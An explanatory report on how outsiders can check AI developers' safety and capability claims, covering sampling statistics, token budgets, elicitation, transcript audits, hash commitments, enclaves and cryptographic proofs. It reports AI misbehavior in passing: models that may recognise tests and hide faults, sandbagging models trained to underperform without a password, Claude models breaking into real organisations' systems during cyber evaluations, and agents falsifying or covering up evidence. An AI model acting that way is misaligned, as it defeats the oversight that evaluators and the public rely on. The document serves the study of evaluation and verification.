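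METR has also found some support for the assumption that a model isn't failing on purpose. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, partly because of an AI's review of the model's written reasoning (*Progress Report*, 2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. This support depends on the developer answering honestly and the model revealing its intentions in its reasoning, so it might not be available for a later model.

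A trend can be reliable even when the individual measurements behind it are not. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel out. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the data to check.

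These reanalyses also weaken the claim that it hardly matters who does the testing. Working outside METR, ErnestScribbler and Fithian found problems in its method, and the experiment with Fable 5.2 exposed a weakness in honeypot tests by adding one sentence. Outsiders can show that a test is flawed if they are free to change it, but they learn little by only repeating it.

The skeptics have a much stronger case about how a capable model would behave when it doesn't detect a test. Paying for more runs doesn't solve this, because extra runs reduce only random error. If a model recognizes every run as a test, 10,000 runs have the same bias as ten. Good behavior may even become harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's faults were so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR says it could become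 more worried, because the model might have learned to hide them. It adds that no traditional test before release can settle whether such a model has fewer faults or is hiding them, since that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

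## Does the result depend on how much is spent?

Extra runs can reveal behavior that is too rare or too slow to show up in a small test, though they can't correct for a model that recognizes every test. If 100 runs usually gave the same result as 100,000, outsiders could check most of a developer's claims cheaply. Otherwise, a small outside test may find no problems only because the tester couldn't afford more runs.

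### How many attempts it takes to find a rare behavior

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of doing something dangerous on each attempt, regardless of what happens on the other attempts. The chance that nothing dangerous happens in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that the tester sees the behavior at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

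| Attempts | Chance of seeing the behavior at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Suppose a model shows an unwanted behavior in about one of every 10,000 requests. A tester who could afford 1,000 attempts would most likely report that the model didn't show it. If users made a million similar requests a day, they would trigger it about 100 times.

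A clean result puts an upper limit on *p*. The limit is the value of *p* that would leave a 5% chance of no successes in *n* attempts. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate in this example. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean attempts. That many might be affordable if each is a short question, but at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, they would cost about $5 million.

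Models trained to refuse harmful requests can still have a small chance of helping each time they are asked. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to trick them. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, with the randomness turned off, it helped with 1.6% of them. When it answered each one 10,000 times with normal randomness, it helped at least once with 74% of them. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

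An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and over so many answers even rare mistakes add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests. Olmo's low figure suggests this judge did better, but some of the increase could still come from the judge's mistakes.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true across a whole benchmark. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a customer-service test on which an agent scored 60% on a single run but 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, the second figure would be about 1.7% (0.6⁸). The agent must have been very likely to succeed on some tasks and very unlikely to succeed on others.

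Extra attempts can help less than the average success rate suggests. If a model solves half the tasks on 20% of attempts and can't solve the rest, its average is 10%. If every task had that 10% chance, 50 attempts per task would be expected to solve over 99% of tasks, but this model would solve only half.

Attempts can also fail for the same reason. If a scaffold stops every run before the model could have finished, 1,000 failed runs are hardly better evidence of what the model can do than one. The 3/*n* limit then applies only to the model in that scaffold.

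The target of an attack sometimes changes between attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a private copy of a program, from live systems, which may lock the attacker out after a few failures. On a live system, each failure can make the next attempt less likely to succeed.

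Repeated attempts help an agent more when it learns whether each one worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let agents resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmitting raised the success rate by 9 points without feedback and by 25 points when the agents found out whether each answer was right. Attackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether a break-in worked.

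Red-teaming is also a sampling problem, but a difficult one because attackers choose which attacks to try. A tester who draws 1,000 attacks at random from a collection and sees them all fail can apply the 3/*n* limit to that collection, but a real attacker may use different attacks or change approach after each failure. Even rewording a request with no attempt at trickery can make a difference. Angell's team had a model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times. For one request, the most effective paraphrase raised another model's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

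A search that finds nothing offers limited protection even against attackers who draw from the same collection. If *p* is at its upper limit of 3/*n*, an attacker who makes another *n* attempts has a 95% chance of success. To hold that chance to about 3%, the tester has to make 100 times as many attempts as the attacker will. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to use 700,000 GPU-hours looking for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but an outsider with a thousandth of that budget could add very little by searching and finding nothing.

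### What agents do with a larger budget

For an agent, *p* also depends on how long each run is allowed to last. Until late 2025, evaluators could cap runs fairly tightly, because most agents got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular published in March 2026, found that this had changed. When AISI raised the budget on its private hacking tasks from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, agents solved a further 8% or so of the tasks.

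Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further point takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

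McFadyen and colleagues tested more than hacking. They ran six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on how its answers scored and five without. The table compares scores at the budget evaluators typically use with scores at the larger budget. Where typical budgets vary, the table uses the highest of them.

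| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

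The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also gave each run credit for its best answer, even if the model had no way to tell which answer that was, so a user without an answer key would often have done worse.

The budget still matters on the two software benchmarks, even though the gains there were small. Evaluators already use large budgets for them, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, performance leveled off within a small budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and a model answering a medical question has no such check.

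On long tasks, extra short runs can't replace a long one. AISI estimates that its 32-step network attack, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand runs capped at 10 million tokens would presumably all have failed, and the 3/*n* rule would have put the chance of success below 0.3%. That figure would be correct for that cap but badly misleading about what the model could do with more tokens. In AISI's data, agents need thousands of tokens for work that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter for safety.

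The token cap also changes how fast AI appears to improve. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. A regulator who saw only the results at the lower cap would underestimate both the current models and the speed of progress.

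Outsiders can sometimes afford these larger tests. At AISI's 50-million-token cap, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The set of hacking puzzles in McFadyen's study has 71 tasks, so at the average price, five runs of each would cost about $3,550 per model. But those runs could use nearly 18 billion tokens, which might exceed the developer's usage limits. Even with full access, the result might be too low, because all ten models that AISI tested on these puzzles were still improving when they reached the cap.

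### How much better elicitation adds

An elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and the most it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model. Such a gap may help explain why OpenAI and Epoch AI published different scores for o3.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), by the independent researcher Jason Starace, compared scaffolds by testing five models on 139 research questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a full plan first, and a third split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points when runs broken by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points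 when they were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may account for some of the difference.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results didn't support this. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's weaker models did, while GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points across scaffolds. A tester therefore can't assume that the newest model will perform well in any reasonable setup. But the most accurate combination on the harder questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a plan written first, was also the cheapest. Finding a good scaffold takes skill and several tries, and a small outside team might do it just as well as the developer.

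Further training can be cheap too. Wei and colleagues gave an imaginary attacker eight hours on one H100 chip, which would cost about $20 to rent. The attacker could make repeated attempts, improve the agent's instructions and scaffold, or train an open model on its own successes. This raised performance on a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students by more than 40% relative to the starting point. Someone who steals or downloads a model can do the same, so a test of the unmodified model may underestimate what they could achieve.

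Money is even less of an obstacle when testers can see inside the model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied 11 small models that researchers had trained to underperform unless they received a password. Adjusting one feature of each model's internal activity to match its honest behavior recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, using as few as two pairs of examples. But the right adjustment depended on how researchers had made the model hide its ability, so the method might fail on a model that had learned to do so in some unknown way.

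All these studies measure abilities, and scaffolds may matter less in tests of whether a model behaves safely. Starace cites a study by Gringras, with 62,808 observations on six leading models, which found that scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

### Where higher spending bought no accuracy

Kapoor and colleagues found many cases in which spending more didn't help. In 21 of their 36 comparisons between a model with little or no reasoning and the same model with more, the extra reasoning left accuracy the same or lowered it. The most expensive run offered the best accuracy available for its price on only one of their nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

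This conflicts with AISI's results less than it seems. The two web-browsing agents used different models and scaffolds, so the price gap doesn't show what either would have done with a larger budget. In the reasoning comparisons, the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while McFadyen's team allowed 16,000 per model call and millions per run. Kapoor and colleagues also ran each task only once per setup, so some of the 21 disappointing results may be due to chance. They did find that agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks.

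Their results are still a good reason not to judge a test by its cost. A developer that spends $1 million on a poor scaffold may learn less than an outsider who spends $10,000 on a good one. Extra money seems to help when it lets a capable agent continue productive work.

### Whether small samples can predict large ones

If testers could forecast the result of a large test from a small one, the developer's budget would matter much less. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each request, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, even when the model would nearly always refuse. They then took the ten requests with the highest probabilities and looked at how quickly the worst case grew as the sample got larger.

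The method assumes that the logarithm of the worst request's probability of producing a harmful answer shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests rises tenfold. For example, suppose that probability is 0.1% for the worst of 100 requests and 1% for the worst of 1,000. Its natural logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives −3.1 and then −2.0, so the forecast is about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

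Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, and overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it. But the researchers never predicted more than three orders of magnitude beyond their data. They also assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt.

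In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predicted how many problems a model would solve if it had up to 1,000 attempts at each. The usual method, which extends a line drawn through the early results, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They got better forecasts by estimating how difficulty varied across the problems and making most of their attempts on the hardest ones. They checked their forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem, so they couldn't test forecasts for chances much below 1 in 10,000. Their method also assumes that the model doesn't learn from one attempt to the next.

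Angell and colleagues save money by sampling from an altered version of the model. They change its internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If a particular harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one-thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so the developer of a closed model can use it but an ordinary customer can't.

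*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of rare behavior from prompts and answers alone. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, then the chance of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. Each step needs only a small sample, and the whole estimate took as few as 200 evaluations. But the method works only if the behavior comes in degrees, as length does. If a model gives no sign of trouble before it does something catastrophic, there are no intermediate steps to measure. The prompts are also artificial strings of text, so Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how often real users would see the behavior.

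*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains a model so that a small sample of tasks predicts its worst case more accurately. An outsider could then make better use of a small budget, but only the developer could do the training.

None of these methods solves the problem of long tasks. If a model needs at least 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, every run with a smaller budget scores zero, and extrapolating from those scores predicts zero at any budget. Counting how many of the 32 steps the model completed would give some warning, but the last few steps might need an ability that the early ones don't. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones, and still lists this as an open question.

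### Which claims depend most on the budget

An outsider can check claims about common behavior for very little money. If a developer reports that its model flatters users in 20% of conversations, 400 conversations are enough to estimate the rate to within about 4 percentage points. Testing a million conversations would give a more precise figure, but the added precision would rarely change anyone's decision.

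The budget affects whether testers find a behavior at all, but once the model has shown it, more spending doesn't change that result. Spending matters more for claims that misbehavior is rare, because lowering the upper limit on its rate tenfold takes ten times as many attempts. Forecasting can reduce the number of attempts needed if the test resembles real use, and access to the model's weights reduces it further.

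Spending matters most for claims that a model can't complete a long, difficult task and claims that safeguards will hold against determined attackers. A cheap test of a long task may end before the ability can appear, and attackers may outspend the tester or try something new. These are also the claims that developers most need to make about their strongest models.

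## What can be checked without repeating the test?

An outsider who can't afford to run a large search may still be able to check the developer's. Published reports are rarely enough. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information seldom includes the exact test conditions or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. But if the developer releases even one more item, such as a working example, a sample of transcripts or a cryptographic record, outsiders can check quite a lot.

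### Confirming one example

Presence results are the easiest to check, because confirming an example can cost far less than finding it. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the search took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most serious find was a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. Anyone with the details can confirm the bug without access to the model, by sending the same traffic to an unpatched copy of OpenBSD and seeing whether it crashes.

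By November 2, six outside security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws that Claude models reported and confirmed 6,009 as real, according to a dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026).

A working exploit proves that a flaw exists, but not that the model found it without help. To check that, an outsider needs the transcript or a chance to run the model. The model may also have remembered the answer. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs, so Carlini and colleagues relied mostly on flaws that nobody had found before.

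An outsider also can't learn much from one example about how often a model succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Someone who saw only one exploit from each could not have told which model was more dangerous.

A developer can't prove that a model lacks a capability by sharing an example. A transcript in which the model fails to break into a network shows only that this attempt failed. Outsiders can refute the developer's claim by getting the model to succeed once, which can be cheap if they have a good idea the developer missed. If they don't succeed, they have to judge how hard and how well the developer tried.

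### Reading a random sample of transcripts

Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts and says the model failed in every one. An outsider can't read them all but could read 150 chosen at random. If the grader got 2% of the runs wrong, the chance that all 150 were graded correctly is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the outsider has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. A sample of 150 would work about as well for 10 million runs as for 10,000.

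The 3/*n* rule also applies to transcripts. If the reader finds no mistakes in 150 transcripts, the error rate is probably below 2%. That is a good check on an average score but a poor one on a claim that the model never succeeded. In an archive of 100,000 transcripts, nearly 2,000 successes could still be mislabeled as failures, and a single one would make the claim false.

Some faults are too rare for a small sample to catch reliably. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organizations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A random sample of 150 runs would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000 transcripts.

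Anthropic found these runs by searching for signs that a model had reached the internet, and it started that search only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. A targeted search can find very rare faults if someone already suspects what they are. Reading randomly chosen runs is better for finding faults nobody expected, as long as they are fairly common.

The reader needs full transcripts and enough expertise to recognize a mistake. If the reader misses half the mistakes, the 95% chance falls to 78%. Reading long transcripts also costs money. METR used roughly $300 in credits per transcript in its on-site investigation at OpenAI, and at that rate a sample of 150 would cost $45,000. The outsider has to pick the sample, because the developer could pick 150 good transcripts. The developer also has to fix the list of transcripts before the outsider picks from it.

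### Missing records and a register of runs

Checking a sample of runs can reveal mistakes only in the runs the developer listed. If a developer tried four scaffolds and handed over only the records for the weakest, an outsider could read every transcript without finding an error. Partial records do sometimes expose a mistake, as in the reanalysis of the Chinchilla paper on training language models, but they can't reveal a successful run that was left out. AI agents have also sometimes falsified or covered up evidence of what they did, and METR wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as they would critical security systems.

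A register of planned runs would help outsiders notice missing ones. Before testing starts, the developer would record the model version, scaffolds, tasks, token budget, number of attempts and grading rule, and give every planned run a number. If run 2,417 is missing at the end, an outsider can ask why. If a tool breaks or somebody thinks of a better scaffold halfway through, the developer could add runs to the register, with a date and a reason, but not delete any.

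A dishonest developer could still test secretly first and register only the scaffold that gave the answer it wanted. An inspector could make that harder by comparing the register with the company's computing records, since thousands of agent runs use a lot of tokens. Without an inspector, the register mostly protects against forgetfulness and against honest people persuading themselves to omit an awkward result, which are probably more common than fraud.

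The register should also contain the score that would count as dangerous. A developer that picks this threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to set it a little higher.

### Reviewing the method

Outsiders can also criticize the design of a test, ideally while the developer still has time to change it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and retrain it. Tests of the released version would therefore have missed much of the danger. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI acted as an attacker and retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it used puzzles in which the model has to break into a system and find a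 hidden piece of text.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High", the threshold below "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High".

METR (2025) reviewed the method without doing the retraining itself. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial of the same procedure on another model, o4-mini. METR and other reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers. The scope was narrow because OpenAI wanted only suggestions that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve elicitation or add tests, and were feasible for it to carry out in 14 business days.

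METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA looked likely to decide whether a model counted as High. These were the six urgent requests and what came of them:

| METR's request | What OpenAI did |
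|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are robust | Fixed faults that had inflated the scores and reran every model |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures in which o3 had planted errors |
| Plot how scores rise with more computing during the test, in biology and hacking | Published a plot for one test |
| State what money, skill and data the attacker has | Defined these in the paper |
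| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for "High" | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counts eight, presumably because it treats the last request in the table as only partly addressed. OpenAI first answered that request by saying that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set a secret threshold before or after the tests. METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests that developers show any new thresholds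 to the public or to reviewers before testing begins.

The review clearly improved the test, and it must have cost far less than repeating the retraining. But METR did not audit the results. It judged from the published paper whether OpenAI had followed its advice, and a method review can't rule out that the final experiments differed from the paper's description. METR also needed OpenAI's approval for its summary. Its conclusions didn't change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft from its discussion of the missing criteria.

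### Rerunning a few tasks of the outsider's choice

An outsider with ordinary access to the model can catch a large error in a score by rerunning a small part of the test. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 20% of 500 hacking tasks. The outsider picks 50 of them at random and runs each once, which would cost $163 at the median price of $3.26 per task that Ndzomga found for a coding benchmark. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the outsider would almost certainly notice the error if the true figure were 50%, but probably not if it were 25%.

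The outsider has to pick the tasks after the developer has committed to a result for each one. They also need the same model version, scaffold and safeguards the developer used, because otherwise a different score could come from the setup rather than from misreporting. At little extra expense, they can also change the names and numbers in some of the tasks to check for memorization, since a model that has memorized the answers should do worse on the altered versions.

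Long tasks are harder to spot-check because each run is expensive. A reviewer can reduce the expense by restarting the agent from a late point in a saved transcript and paying only for the remaining steps. In July Anthropic said it was discussing a review that would give METR roughly the access this requires: all the transcripts of Anthropic's incidents and the ability to sample from the relevant models.

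When a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, an outsider with enough money for ten runs would do better to try a different scaffold or a much larger token budget than to repeat the developer's setup.

### Committing to a record with a hash

Sampling, registers and small reruns all depend on the developer not changing its records after an outsider starts asking questions. A cryptographic hash can prevent that without making the records public. It works like this:

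1. The developer writes the file it wants to fix in place, such as a test plan, and adds a long random string to it.
2. It puts the file through a hash function such as SHA-3, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code.
3. It publishes the code and keeps the file secret.
4. When it later reveals the file, anyone can put it through the same formula and compare the codes.

Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to construct a second file with the same code. The random string protects files that are easy to guess. Without it, if the file contained only the word "pass" or "fail", an outsider could hash both words and see which result matched the code.

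Anthropic did this with software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. When it announced the model in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing them would have helped criminals. Carlini and colleagues instead published 15 hashes of reports and exploits, for targets including web browsers, Linux and a phone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw. By November, the ledger on Anthropic's dashboard had grown to 7,349 hashes.

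A hash proves only that somebody had a particular file by a particular time. Carlini and colleagues say that the files "could be empty". Someone could also commit to two opposite predictions and later reveal only the correct one. Anthropic's ledger partly guards against this because withdrawn entries stay on the list with their hashes. The ledger's dates are less useful because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. A skeptic should rely instead on an independent copy of the page.

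The same method would suit safety tests. OpenAI could have published a hash of its thresholds before it tested gpt-oss, kept the thresholds private, and shown METR later that they hadn't changed. One hash can also cover a whole archive. The developer hashes every transcript, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code is left (a Merkle tree). Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts would take 18 rounds, and the developer could then prove that a given transcript was in the archive from the start by supplying only that transcript and 18 codes. An outsider could draw 150 transcripts at random, and the developer couldn't rewrite an embarrassing one without being detected. The developer could still have left out a run, or made one up, before hashing the archive.

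### Testing inside secure hardware

A developer can show that a record is genuine by running the test in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for AI tests.

The enclave starts with software that anyone can inspect, and the chip signs a statement of exactly what was loaded. After both sides check the signature, the developer sends in an encrypted model and the evaluator sends in an encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and releases the score with another signed statement, which ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The score and statement go into a public log. If the developer later serves customers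 from an enclave too, those customers can check that the model answering them is the one in the log.

Schnabl and colleagues ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in an enclave without a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor with as many cores, and $0.12 on a GPU, so the enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but by its own prices that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU.) The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second, so one of AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs would take more than ten months. The researchers had to compress the model to make it fit, and it answered 51.4% of the questions on a multiple-choice exam correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version.

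Some GPUs now support enclaves too, and Schnabl and colleagues expected these to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind let outsiders use such GPUs to test a commercial model in August 2026. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the test, gives further details in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute put unpublished prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, so it couldn't train a later model on the prompts.

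Anthropic and Britain's AISI had tried the same software in 2024, but they used GPT-2, an old public model, and public questions, so neither side had a secret to protect. CAISI, the American institute, has agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

Enclaves replace trust in the developer with trust in whoever makes and runs the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. In the August pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud service, so a very suspicious evaluator might not find the result convincing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several makers' hardware and letting readers decide which to believe. Readers would then be less likely to accept a false result, but a thief would have more places to steal the model from.

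### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that shows somebody carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. It doesn't depend on trusted hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to evaluations. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and attaches a proof to each benchmark answer, showing that a model with that hash produced it. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. A customer who later suspects the developer has swapped the model can challenge the developer to prove an answer in the same way.

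These proofs were slow to produce. For South and colleagues' example language model, which had 250,000 parameters, proving one step of output took 46 minutes, though checking the proof took less than three seconds. The next year, *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. At that rate, proving a 100-token answer would take about three days.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one for open-weight models and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that keeps the weights hidden. The table also includes zkLLM, an older system, with the timing from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

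| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one step | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

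Sable takes about 0.02 seconds per token to produce a proof. That is more than 100,000 times faster than the system in *DiFR*, and on a larger model, although the hardware and the guarantees differ. A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, a run of 50 million tokens would cost about $780, but Solberg's longest proof covered only 16,384 tokens. About 20,000 proofs would also reveal the weights of a closed model. FlashProve avoids this problem, but its proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same prompt, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of the model's output.

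The model in the proof also differs from the model that people use. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary slightly with the hardware. Sable and FlashProve need exact whole numbers, so they replace the model with a close imitation. Solberg's imitation of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks may hardly change, but in a long agent run one different token can change everything after it.

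Song tries to avoid the imitation by checking random pieces of the real computation. The default version makes 315 checks, and a provider could still skip just under half of the work undetected. Limiting this to a tenth takes 2,073 checks and 6.6 times as much computing. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI* also checks random pieces. It takes 5.8 milliseconds to lock the record of a computation and 12 milliseconds to check a proof, but each proof reveals some of the weights. Other methods, such as comparing fingerprints of the model's internal activity, verify an answer with less computing. Song notes that the person checking needs the weights, so these methods would suit an evaluator who works inside the company.

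### What a valid proof leaves open

Enclaves and proofs can show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was good. South and colleagues write that their certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself." A developer that set the token cap too low for a long task could publish a valid proof that its model failed. The proof would also be valid if a model behaved well because it recognized the test.

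A developer could also run a certified test 20 times and publish the result it liked best. Schnabl and colleagues' public log would prevent this only if the enclave recorded every session, including abandoned ones.

Agent tests are harder still to certify, because much of the action takes place outside the model. South and colleagues found that even a simple coding benchmark would be much harder to certify without revealing the code the model writes, since the proof would have to cover running the code as well as writing it. In a simulated break-in, a proof would have to cover the attacked machines, the agent's tools and the grader, over hundreds of steps. These methods could more realistically show that the model a company tested is the one it later released, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust.

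## What outsiders found when they checked developers' claims

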